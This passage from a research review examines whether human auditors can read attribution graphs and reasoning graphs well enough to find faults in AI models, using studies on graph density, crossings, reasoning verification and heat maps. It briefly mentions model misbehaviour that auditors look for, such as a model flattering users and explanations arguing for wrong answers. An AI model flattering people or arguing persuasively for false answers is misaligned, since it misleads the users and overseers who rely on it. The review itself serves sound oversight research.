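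Extra nodes make each node harder to find, and extra links multiply the possible paths. Researchers often measure density as the number of links per node. Each link has two ends, so the average node has 4 neighbours at a density of 2 and 12 at a density of 6. If every node had exactly the average number of neighbours, a reader tracing three links from one node without doubling back would have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible routes at density 2 and 12 × 11 × 11 = 1,452 at density 6.

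Crossing lines also make a graph harder to read, because at each crossing the reader can start following the wrong line. A graph with m links has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of links that might cross, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 links and 44,850 for 300, though most pairs don't cross.

Cognitive load theory, which psychologists first developed to improve teaching, helps explain why this matters. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of load that compete for people's limited working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, extraneous load from how the task is presented, and germane load from learning patterns that will make similar tasks easier. In a graph, the number of paths to compare adds intrinsic load, and a tangle of lines adds extraneous load. A better layout can remove the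 tangle, but it can't reduce the number of paths to compare.

*Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) is the classic account of when a diagram is easier to use than text. It compares how much work a reader must do to use the same information in a diagram and in sentences. Someone with a list of sentences may have to search the whole list for each fact. A diagram can put related facts in the same place, so the reader often finds the next fact beside the last one and can recognise some relationships at a glance. This helps only if the diagram is laid out that way and the reader knows what to look for.

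In the small Dallas diagram, a reader can see what the Texas box influences by following its arrows. With a written list of links, they would have to look for every mention of Texas. A dense graph loses much of this advantage because a node with 50 neighbours can't be close to all of them on the page, so the reader has to search the drawing for them.

### The point at which people lose the path

Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues looked for the size at which node-link diagrams stop being usable. They showed 42 graphs of 25 to 175 nodes to 22 people with a background in computer science. In each graph they highlighted two nodes and asked how many nodes lay between them on the shortest path. The correct answer was always between one and six, and participants could also answer "unsure". Participants could not zoom, filter or highlight anything.

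| Links per node | Average neighbours per node | Size from which people were wrong or unsure more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 nodes |
| 4 | 8 | 75 nodes |
| 6 | 12 | 50 nodes |

At the highest density, accuracy on graphs of 75 or more nodes was about 17%, no better than guessing among six answers.

Participants rated larger graphs as more difficult at every density. At density 6, however, they took no longer over large graphs than small ones, probably because they soon saw that the task was too hard and chose "unsure". When the researchers left out the unsure answers, response times did increase with size. An experimenter who timed auditors would therefore need to allow for quick decisions made because the diagram seemed hopeless.

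The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), pupil size and heart rate variability, all of which can change with mental effort. On graphs that participants found easy, the EEG activity was mainly towards the back of the head, which fits judging distances by eye. On hard graphs, other areas were more active, including the left frontal region, which the researchers associate with working memory. They think people had switched to a step-by-step search, but this is tentative because the EEG recordings were noisy and the analysis covered only the last five seconds before each answer.

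As the graphs became harder, pupil size and most of the EEG measures first rose and then fell. The researchers suspect that participants had stopped trying. The heart measure did not fall, perhaps because it also responds to stress. The analysis excluded unsure answers, so some people seem to have reduced their effort and given an answer anyway. An auditor with an overly complex circuit diagram might likewise report a conclusion without properly checking it.

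These thresholds are only rough guides, since they come from one task, one type of network and one layout program. *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (Saket, Simonetto and colleagues, 2014) reports much better performance on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes. Participants looked for shortest paths, listed a node's neighbours and picked out the most connected node. The 12 people who used ordinary node-link diagrams were right about 80% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 86% to 76% as density rose from 1 to 4 links per node. However, they could zoom and pan, they answered multiple-choice questions, and their densest graphs had fewer links per node than the graphs the earlier participants did worst on.

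Few other experiments have tested graphs near the limit of what people can read. Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, surveyed 152 experiments with node-link diagrams and found that the median graph had about 50 nodes and 73 links. Three quarters of the experiments used at most 100 nodes and 200 links, and most of those with larger graphs tested interactive tools that showed only part of the graph at a time. Many used exactly 20, 50 or 100 nodes, which suggests that the experimenters simply picked round numbers. Experimenters reported the number of links for only 87 of the 152, although even a small graph can be hard to read if it is dense. In one experiment, people already made more errors on a graph with 25 nodes and 98 links, which the experimenters attributed to overload.

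### Crossings, bends and straight paths

Part of the difficulty of reading a graph comes from how it is drawn. To isolate the effect of the drawing, Purchase (1997), in *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?*, gave 55 computer science students ten drawings of the same graph, which had 16 nodes and 28 links. The drawings came in pairs that differed mainly in one property: line crossings, bends in the lines, symmetry, the angles between lines leaving a node, or alignment to a grid. For each drawing, the students gave the length of the shortest path between two nodes. They also worked out the fewest nodes, and the fewest links, they would have to remove to separate two nodes.

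The students made an average of 0.29 errors over the three questions when the graph had few crossings and 0.80 when it had many, and they took more than twice as long with many crossings. Extra bends raised average errors from 0.24 to 0.53. Symmetry saved time but did not reduce errors, and the other two properties had no significant effect.

Purchase concluded that crossings were by far the most important of the five. This ranking is less certain than the effect itself, because there is no common scale for comparing a difference in crossings with a difference in bends. Still, the students made nearly three times as many errors with a worse layout of the same graph, which had only 16 nodes. Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025) list crossings among the most widely used measures of layout quality.

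In *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics*, Ware, Purchase and colleagues (2002) studied what makes a path slow to follow. They used fairly sparse graphs of 42 nodes, and people found the shortest path correctly 93% of the time. The number of steps on the path best predicted how long this took. The next best predictor was the path's continuity, with fairly straight paths easier to follow than zigzagging ones. Crossings on the path itself also slowed people down, but the total number of crossings in the drawing was not a good predictor.

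The 2020 experiment gave the opposite result. The numbers of nodes, links and crossings in the whole graph could each account for about 70% of the variation in difficulty between graphs, whereas the length and straightness of the shortest path were poor predictors on their own. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people found the path quickly in the earlier, easier graphs, so its shape determined their speed. They suggest that in the harder graphs people examined many wrong paths first, so the rest of the graph affected them too. Larger graphs also had more links and more crossings, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three was responsible.

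A designer who knows which path in a circuit diagram is important can draw it straight, with no crossings, and an auditor checking a specific suspicion may then find it easily. But an auditor with no suspicion has to consider the other paths too, and this layout may make them harder to follow.

### Tables and text as alternatives

A designer can avoid crossings entirely by replacing the drawing with a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever a link joins two of them. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared the two formats on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes, the densest of which had 3,600 links. Participants could highlight nodes in both formats. The seven tasks included finding a node by name, the most connected node, a neighbour shared by two nodes,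 and a path.

Fekete (2014) later summarised the results in a talk, saying that node-link diagrams were preferable for small, sparse graphs of 20 nodes. For larger or denser graphs, people read matrices better on every task except finding a path. *Matrices or node link diagrams* (Keller, Eckert and Clarkson, 2006) confirmed earlier comparisons of the two formats through further experiments with engineering models.

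Tracing paths is a large part of an attribution graph's purpose, so a matrix would be a poor replacement. But an auditor who only wants to know which features contributed most to "say Austin" doesn't need to trace a path, and could probably find the answer faster in a table sorted by link weight.

The closest experiments to comparing a circuit diagram with a written list of its links come from programming. In LabVIEW, a commercial programming language, people build programs by drawing boxes and connecting them with wires. In *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, Green and Petre (1992) criticised the general claim that visual programs are inherently better, although LabVIEW's designers and users had high hopes for the format.

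In the original experiment, which they ran with Rachel Bellamy in 1991, five people with at least six months of LabVIEW experience read rules that determined an action from a set of conditions, such as grilling food that is leafy and green. Two versions of the rules were text and two were LabVIEW diagrams. Participants worked out the action from the conditions in some questions and the conditions from the action in others. They took twice as long to answer with the diagrams, according to a review by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*. In a separate task, participants judged whether two programs side by side were the same. They were fastest with two texts and slowest with two diagrams, according to Arab's 2017 slides on the work. Auditors would face a similar task if they compared attribution graphs for two prompts.

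Five people is a very small sample, so Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (*Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*, 1997) repeated the first task with nine programmers who had little or no experience of LabVIEW.

| Format | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | 193 |
| Nested boxes | 107 |
| Text, conditions first | 67 |
| Text, action first | 57 |

Participants complained that the wires were hard to follow, especially where they crossed, so Kiper and his co-authors gave another nine programmers a version that highlighted the relevant wires when they clicked on a condition or an action. The average time fell to 92 seconds, or 104 after adjusting for the new group's faster general speed. Highlighting cut the time by almost half, but the diagram was still slower than the text.

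Training explains some of the gap. Green and Petre also watched people at work, as Blackwell and colleagues describe. Expert electronics designers chose a strategy to suit each question and used the grouping of parts in a drawing to help work out its meaning. Less experienced LabVIEW programmers changed strategy halfway through a task and seemed not to notice the groupings. Petre later argued in *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) that the choice between text and pictures matters less than whether a format follows the conventions experts expect.

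In Kiper and colleagues' second experiment, people who worked with technology but did not program were also slower with diagrams than with text, though by a smaller proportion than the programmers. Years of reading code had probably given the programmers an extra advantage with text. Few people have practised reading circuit diagrams of language models, so a trial with beginners could underestimate what trained auditors would achieve. But training may not be enough, since the original LabVIEW participants were regular users and still did better with text.

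Blackwell and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment with another kind of diagram, the flowchart, in which programming students understood conditional rules faster and more accurately from flowcharts than from text. The questions were about the order in which a program does things, which flowcharts show. The reviewers found no study in which flowcharts had a practical advantage across the full range of programming work. They expect diagrams to be better for some problems and worse for others, partly because of the effort needed to find information, much as Larkin and Simon had argued.

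People's opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. Whitley and Blackwell (1997), in *Visual Programming*, surveyed 227 LabVIEW programmers, and the sample they analysed was confident that LabVIEW's visual programming had more advantages than disadvantages. The programmers may well have been right, since they were judging a whole product, including its library of ready-made parts, but their confidence does not show that they could read the diagrams quickly.

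### How far the limits apply to circuit diagrams

Even after pruning, many attribution graphs are far beyond the limits found in these experiments. A graph with 500 nodes and 10,000 links, for example, has 20 links per node, more than three times the density at which people failed on most graphs of 50 nodes. Nobody could reliably trace paths by eye in a drawing of the whole graph. Hand-simplified diagrams, such as the one for Dallas, have few boxes and arrows and are well within the range that people can read. In practice, an auditor will therefore work with a reduced version, and its usefulness will depend on what is lost in the reduction.

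Software can show the reader a large graph a little at a time. The survey by Yoghourdjian and colleagues describes a tool that draws all the neighbours of a selected node close to it. Its designers tested it on two graphs of 1,000 nodes, and people made more errors and took longer on the one with 2,488 links than on the one with 1,485. In another experiment, participants using interactive highlighting on a graph of 900 nodes and 2,500 links were wrong more than half the time. All three graphs had fewer than 3 links per node. Interactive tools reduce how much the reader sees at once, but someone exploring one neighbourhood still has to remember the others.

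Another option is to group nodes, as interpretability researchers do when they build supernodes. Green and Petre examined visual programming tools in a later paper, summarised on the software research site It Will Never Work in Theory (2012). They found that large visual programs could place "severe demands on working memory", but also that visual languages made abstraction easier to manage, because a programmer can hide details inside a box.

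Saket and his co-authors tested a milder form of grouping, in which coloured regions enclosed related nodes. Accuracy on paths and neighbours was 83% with the regions and 80% without them, not a significant difference. On questions about the groups themselves, people did better with the regions, reaching 95%. An earlier experiment had found that group regions made path and neighbour tasks harder, which Saket and colleagues attribute to groups that were split into scattered pieces and labels that covered some nodes. Good grouping seems not to hurt performance on paths and neighbours, but every node stayed visible in these experiments, whereas a supernode hides its members.

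Filtering out more weak links is probably the most effective way to make paths easier to trace, but it also hides those links from the auditor, who already can't see what pruning removed.

Path tracing is also only part of an audit, and some other parts are easier. An auditor might scan the boxes for an alarming label, such as one that mentions deception. Participants in Saket's experiment did similar tasks, such as finding a named node, finding names that began with a certain letter and counting the members of a group. When the number of links quadrupled, their accuracy on these tasks did not fall significantly, though they took 33% longer. An auditor could therefore scan a graph that is too dense to trace, at least if the boxes don't overlap. The links in an attribution graph also have a direction, so a designer can place the prompt at one end and the answer at the other. This should make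 paths easier to follow than in the networks that most of these experiments used.

An attribution graph is more demanding in other ways. The reader has to consider how strong each link is and whether it supports or suppresses the next feature. The boxes in Saket's experiment contained familiar words, such as the names of countries and foods, whereas a feature's label may be vague or wrong. Anyone can check the answer to a shortest-path question by counting, but an auditor who has found a path must still decide whether it is a fault. In the cosine example, someone could correctly follow every arrow from the user's suggested 4 back to the model's 0.8 and still conclude that the model was sensibly checking the user's work.

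## Experiments in which people check reasoning drawn as a graph

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether people can both follow a model's reasoning and recognise faults in it. The experiments that included graphs used reasoning graphs, not circuit diagrams. Participants saw a question and a model's solution, decided whether the solution was right and, in some experiments, pointed to the step where it went wrong.

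### School maths as text and as a graph

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Runtao Zhou and colleagues compared a graph with plain text and two other formats. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four who answered so quickly or slowly that they had probably guessed or lost concentration. The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths questions. One asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long.

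Each student judged ten solutions in a single format and named the faulty step in any solution they rejected. The formats were:

- plain text
- stepped text, which appears one step at a time
- pseudocode, in which each line calculates a quantity, as in a computer program
- a graph, whose boxes hold quantities and whose lines stand for the operations connecting them

Unlike the plain text, the last three also put the question beside the solution, summarised the important numbers, gave each variable its own colour and let students move back and forth through the steps.

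| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on verdicts and localisation. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports a significant overall effect on time, but it prints the same value of the test statistic for verdicts, localisation and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them.

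Much of the improvement probably came from the extra features. Stepped text, which had these features but no graph, improved verdicts by 7.1 points and localisation by 13.2, compared with 12.1 and 19.1 for the graph. The graph's lead over stepped text in verdicts was not statistically significant. The graph also had text beneath it, so students who did well with it may have been reading the text.

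A bigger problem is that nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average.

The scores show that students with the graph flagged more of the errors. Because faulty solutions make up nine tenths of the score, the hit rate must have been between 84% and 95% with the graph and between 71% and 82% with plain text, whatever the false-alarm rates were. But students with the graph could have flagged more errors because they were more likely to flag any solution, correct or faulty. The table below combines the reported scores with invented false-alarm rates to show how this could happen.

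| | Plain text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| Invented false-alarm rate | 10% | 23% |
| Hit rate that would follow | 71.7% | 86.6% |
| d′ | 1.85 | 1.84 |

With these figures, the graph would have raised the score by 12 points without making students any better at telling faulty solutions from sound ones. The experiment could hardly rule this out, because each format had only about 31 students and each student saw one sound solution. The difference between 10% and 23% is therefore about four students.

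The localisation results are better evidence for the interactive formats. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a blind guess at the faulty one would be right at most a quarter of the time, and extra guesses could not have raised localisation by 19 points. Some of the gain could still have come from students with the graph being more willing to report a step they only half suspected.

Locating an error is also useful because the reader can then tell the model where it is. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an online experiment that measured how often a participant's comment on a particular step led the model to correct its answer.

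Zhou and colleagues say they chose this mix of cases because they wanted every student to see all nine error types, which included wrong calculations, missing steps and confused units. Adding an equal number of sound solutions would have meant 18 questions and tired students. They could have shown each student five sound solutions and five faulty ones, and varied the error types between students. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which compared five ways of presenting answers in text, gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, so rejecting every answer would have scored only 50%.

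### The same argument as text and as a graph

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared text and graphs more closely. They used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to write each explanation as an argument map, in which boxes contain premises and conclusions and each line shows that one statement supports or opposes another. They then produced both formats from the same map. The text version had headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot answer. The graph version shortened each statement to a few words and showed the full sentence when the participant pointed at it. Participants could also collapse branches of the graph, so the two versions still differed in more than layout.

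The 204 participants, recruited online, each saw one format and one kind of puzzle. Those given verbal puzzles had, for example, to work out the order of seven objects from a list of clues, while those given visual puzzles chose which panel would complete a pattern of shapes. Participants first gave their own answer, then read the explanation and gave a final answer.

Five of the 15 explanations supported a wrong answer. For each of these, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and had the model write an argument for it. A participant who rejected every explanation would have been right only a third of the time. Because each person also saw ten sound explanations, the experiment could measure false alarms much better than the maths study.

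| Change with the graph, in percentage points | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles only | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) | −14.4 | −19.9 | no significant change |
| Rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the right one | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejecting a right answer | no significant change | no significant change | +18.6 |

On hard verbal puzzles, participants accepted wrong answers 20 points less often with the graph than with the text. They also seem to have rejected right answers about 4 points more often. That estimate follows from the reported 5.7-point rise in appropriate decisions, meaning right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected, given that four of the ten hard explanations were wrong. Together, the two changes suggest that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the graph, unless they had almost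 never rejected right answers with the text.

The graph had no reliable benefit on easy verbal puzzles. Wang and colleagues conclude that an explicit structure helps only when the reasoning is hard enough. This is plausible, but each participant saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong explanation, and the graph's effect on appropriate decisions did not differ significantly between easy and hard puzzles (p = 0.068).

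On visual puzzles, both easy and hard, the graph led people to correct fewer errors and reject more sound explanations than text did. They spent 28.2 seconds on each puzzle with the graph and 36.7 with text. The researchers suspect that the graph's tidy structure made people feel they understood the explanations without checking them.

### When a graph fits the task

Larkin and Simon's point about keeping related facts together helps explain why the same design helped with one kind of puzzle and hurt with the other. In an ordering puzzle, each deduction depends on certain clues and earlier deductions, and the graph shows these dependencies. The reader can check whether each box follows from the boxes that support it.

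In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the picture, so readers have to look away from the graph to check a claim in a box, such as that the left-hand shapes go from small to medium to large. They then have to remember both the pattern and their place in the argument. Many participants, including about a quarter of those who had the text version, asked the researchers to highlight the relevant shapes in the picture itself.

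The kinds of error in the explanations support the same conclusion. Before the experiment, the researchers examined 60 generated explanations of wrong answers. Half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, which was most common in the verbal puzzles. In 43%, the evidence was false or invented, especially in the visual puzzles. A graph can help people notice a bad inference because it puts the premises next to the conclusion, but it does little to expose a false premise, since true and false premises look the same in the graph.

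Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that graphs are bad for visual problems in general, since they tested only argument maps with shortened text. A graph with pieces of the picture in its boxes might have worked better.

The graph's benefit also depended on how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, which they answered four questions about before the puzzles. The higher their score, the more the graph reduced their acceptance of wrong answers, but the more it also increased their rejection of right ones, so part of its effect on high scorers was to make them more suspicious. When the researchers split participants at the middle score, the graph reduced over-reliance in verbal puzzles by 19.5 points in the upper half, with no reliable change in the lower half.

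Professional auditors probably enjoy analysis more than most people, so they may benefit more from a graph than the average participant. They may also raise more false alarms.

### Adding structure to the text

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six ways of organising written reasoning, none of them drawn as a graph. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six formats, then put a single error into some of the solutions.

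Fifty students took part. The table gives the raw counts, because the groups are small.

| Format | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Faulty step found | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several chains and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
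| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

Five students saw no difference in helpfulness. The figures for finding the faulty step cover only cases where a student flagged a faulty solution and named a step.

Lim and colleagues conclude that plain chain of thought was best for verification. It had the lowest false-alarm rate (7.7%) and the highest localisation (95.5%), but also the lowest hit rate (91.7%). Its d′ works out at about 2.8, slightly below the 2.9 for direct answers, and the other formats range from 2.2 to 2.7. With so few cases, these differences could easily be luck. The worst format had only three more false alarms than plain chain of thought. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging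 an error, so some of the false alarms came from students who were merely unsure.

The advantage of plain chain of thought in locating errors is harder to dismiss. Students found the faulty step in 21 of 22 cases with it, but in only about half with the plan or the template, possibly because those two formats state the approach before carrying it out, so a student who notices a problem has two places to look for its source. Students did almost as well with the series of smaller questions, which does not have this repetition, as with plain chain of thought.

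Even so, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of format from the effect of content. Each format needed a different prompt, so the solutions also differed in length, wording and detail. For the general-knowledge problems, the researchers put errors into only two of the six formats. Each student did the error task on a single problem, shown in all six formats in random order. After working through the first version, they may have known the right answer, which would have made errors in the later versions easier to find.

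The researchers also asked students which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was low for every format, between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the plan, the smaller questions and the template. Headings and subdivisions may show readers how a solution is organised without showing which part matters.

The apparent conflict between these results and the maths study, where plain text did worst, may arise because the studies varied different things. Zhou and colleagues showed students the same solution in different ways, whereas Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote. Both results would make sense if readers benefit from seeing a short argument more clearly but not from extra material about how it is organised.

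### Longer reasoning

The solutions in these experiments were short, but models trained to reason at length often write far more, and much of it can be repeated checking. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built three displays for the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its full chain of thought. The displays were a node-link diagram, a set of nested boxes and a timeline.

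The researchers left the node-link diagram out of the main experiment after four experts tried all three displays. One expert valued the diagram's arrows, but the others preferred the timeline and the boxes. The researchers concluded that when there were many steps, the diagram was no better than reading from left to right or top to bottom, because lines crossed and people had to search the drawing. Four people's opinions are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier research on crossings.

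Eighteen people then used the two remaining displays and the plain text, each for a different problem. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with either display than with the text, and reported significantly less mental effort with the boxes. They were also much better at estimating how much of the reasoning was checking with the displays, but this was easy because the displays showed the proportion directly.

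None of this helped them judge the model's answers. They were right 17 times out of 18 with the text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The experiment shows that people can understand a model's strategy better without becoming better at judging its answer. But the questions were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement, so we can't conclude that the displays are useless for finding errors.

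*When the Chain Breaks* kept the node-link diagram and added automatic error detection. Software checks each written step against web sources or with a logic program, then marks suspected errors in red and marks the later steps that depend on them. In one session, a mathematics student examined a 97-step solution. She started at the answer and followed the red lines back to the original mistake. The model had borrowed from the thousands column in a subtraction without reducing the thousands digit.

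This is a good example of a graph helping someone trace the cause of an error, but much of the help came from the red markings. The 16 participants rated the system an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The study had no comparison group using plain text, and the ratings do not measure how many errors people found or how many sound steps they wrongly rejected.

Someone who trusts this software's red markings would wrongly reject many sound steps. In a separate test on 13 solutions, the software found about 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The designers accepted more false flags so that the software would miss fewer errors, and they rely on the user to identify the false ones.

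Participants also complained that the graph was too dense. One said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

### Preferred formats and effective formats

In several of these experiments, the format that people liked was not the one that helped them most.

| Experiment | Preferred format | Format with the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Graph for overall satisfaction, stepped text for future study | Graph |
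| Wang and colleagues, verbal puzzles | Text | Graph |
| Wang and colleagues, visual puzzles | Graph | Text |
| Lim and colleagues | A plan, then its execution | Plain chain of thought, for localisation |
| Felder and colleagues | Nested boxes | No clear difference in judging answers |

*Graphionale* is the clearest case of people preferring the format that led them to worse decisions. On verbal puzzles, where the graph improved their decisions, they rated it 0.76 points lower than text for satisfaction on a seven-point scale, and 0.72 lower for usability. On visual puzzles, where the graph made their decisions worse, they rated it 0.74 points higher for satisfaction and 0.68 higher for helpfulness. They found the graph more mentally demanding on both kinds of puzzle, so effort alone does not explain the difference in ratings.

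Some of the dissatisfaction with the graph may have arisen because it exposed the AI's errors. This can make a tool unpleasant to use, and people may blame the tool for the errors. Nearly 23% of people who used the graph for verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with about 6% of those who used it for visual puzzles. One participant stopped trusting the AI after noticing a mistake.

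The gap between opinion and performance is less clear in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. Students most often chose the series of smaller questions as the format that made it easiest to see where reasoning went wrong. Their opinion was reasonable, because they found the faulty step in 19 of 21 cases with that format, the second-best result. The format also had the highest false-alarm rate, which the researchers present as a sharp conflict with the students' opinion. Plain chain of thought, which had the best result for finding the faulty step, came joint second in the overall vote.

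People sometimes prefer a format that makes them perform worse, so their preferences can't replace a test of performance. This matters for circuit diagrams because interpretability researchers often develop tools by trying them out and asking colleagues for their opinions. A popular display could make its users worse at finding faults, as the argument maps did with visual puzzles.

### From checking a solution to auditing a circuit

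All these tasks let participants check the answer without the graph. A student can work out that the bathroom measures 5 feet by 10, so its area is 50 square feet, and reject any solution with a different total. Wang and colleagues even had participants answer each puzzle before seeing the explanation. An auditor of a circuit often starts with an acceptable answer, such as "Austin" in the Dallas example, so checking the answer would not reveal faulty reasoning.

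The faults in these experiments were also easier to define than model misbehaviour. In the maths study and in Lim and colleagues' experiment, the researchers put a known error in a particular step, and anyone who understood the problem could agree that it was wrong. A model's misbehaviour may not be located in a single step. If a model flatters its users, the features for the user's opinion and for the model's reply may both be working normally, and the fault is that the first influences the second too much. The auditor has to decide how much influence is too much, and no participant in these experiments had to make a decision like that.

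Missing steps also mean different things in the two kinds of graph. A reasoning graph can include everything the model wrote, so a gap is often a sign of bad reasoning. Among the 60 explanations of wrong answers that Wang and colleagues examined, 17% left out essential evidence. In an attribution graph, a gap may appear because the graph was pruned, contains an error node or doesn't account for attention. Auditors who treated every such gap as a fault would raise many false alarms, but if they learned to ignore gaps they might miss a real fault.

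Participants in the maths study spent about a minute on each solution, whereas experts have needed hours to understand an attribution graph. Faults were also far more common in the study than misbehaviour is likely to be in a real audit. Someone who expects most cases to be faulty will look harder and flag faults more readily than someone who has examined a hundred diagrams and found nothing.

The results are most relevant when an auditor asks about a path, such as whether a user's suggested answer influenced the model's calculation. The links in an attribution graph represent that kind of influence, so the graph suits the question much as an argument map suits an ordering puzzle. But to check whether a feature labelled "deception" represents deception, the auditor has to leave the graph, as participants did with the visual puzzles, and read the passages that activate the feature. A neat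 drawing could make that check seem unnecessary.

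## Experiments in which people look for a defective model

An auditor may also have to decide whether a model as a whole is fit to use. Between 2020 and 2023, several research teams asked people to make such decisions. Most of the models were image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories and are much simpler than today's language models, and most of the explanations they were shown were heat maps. Later experiments have used language models, but not circuit diagrams.

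### What a heat map shows

A heat map colours the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's output. The simplest method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this calculation over many noisy copies of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the activity of a late layer and highlights broader regions.

Suppose a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because the husky is standing in snow. A heat map would colour the snowy part of the picture, while a circuit diagram might contain a box labelled "snow" with an arrow to "wolf". Heat maps have no labels or intermediate steps, so experiments with them can't show how much these would help an auditor. But both kinds of explanation cover one input at a time and leave the reader to decide whether the model's reasons are acceptable. Any difficulties this causes probably apply to circuit diagrams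 too.

### Faults that the predictions give away

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of them had some experience of machine learning. The classifier, a ResNet-50, had to tell ten dog breeds apart. Participants saw a sound version and four faulty situations:

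- The researchers had shuffled the labels on the training pictures.
- They had reset the model's last layer to random numbers.
- They gave a sound model breeds that it had never seen.
- They had given each breed its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles, so the model could learn the background instead of the dog.

Participants looked at pictures of four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell. They firmly rejected the model with shuffled labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. They also rejected the model with the random layer and the one given unfamiliar breeds because of wrong predictions. These faults were obvious from the output, so participants didn't need the heat maps to notice them.

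Detecting the fault in the model that had learned to rely on backgrounds is the task most like an auditor's. The researchers tested this model on pictures with the same backgrounds as in training, so its predictions were presumably mostly right, but for the wrong reason.

| Type of heat map | Mean rating, sound model | Mean rating, background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the simplest method) | 3.88 | 2.35 |
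| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models from the heat maps, noting that ratings of the background model varied widely and that some people still recommended it. The average ratings are more encouraging. With two of the three types of map, people rated the background model at least 1.5 points below the sound one. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly above the sound one. This difference between map types suggests that participants did not look only at the predictions.

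It is unclear how much the maps helped, because every participant had them. Someone who noticed a dog on an odd background could have become suspicious without a map. The researchers also warn that people may have relied on the model's predictions because they can recognise dog breeds, and might behave differently with a subject they know nothing about.

Some faults could not be seen in the maps, however skilled the reader. In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained one classifier on correct labels and another with 10% of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled pictures, the two models' maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Several other mapping methods produced much the same map even after the researchers randomised the model's upper layers. Before a trial of circuit diagrams, experimenters should check that planting the fault changes the diagram,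 or they could blame auditors for missing a fault that the diagram did not show.

People seem to value predictions above highlighting. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts sorted 1,000 article summaries with help from XLNet, a language model from 2019. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, but rated the highlighted words no higher than about 3. The study measured only opinions, so it doesn't show which kind of help would expose an error.

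### Suspected and unsuspected cues

A spurious cue is a detail that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. For example, if one hospital treats most of the arthritis patients, a model may learn to predict arthritis from that hospital's tag on an X-ray. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can discover such a cue when they don't know in advance what it is.

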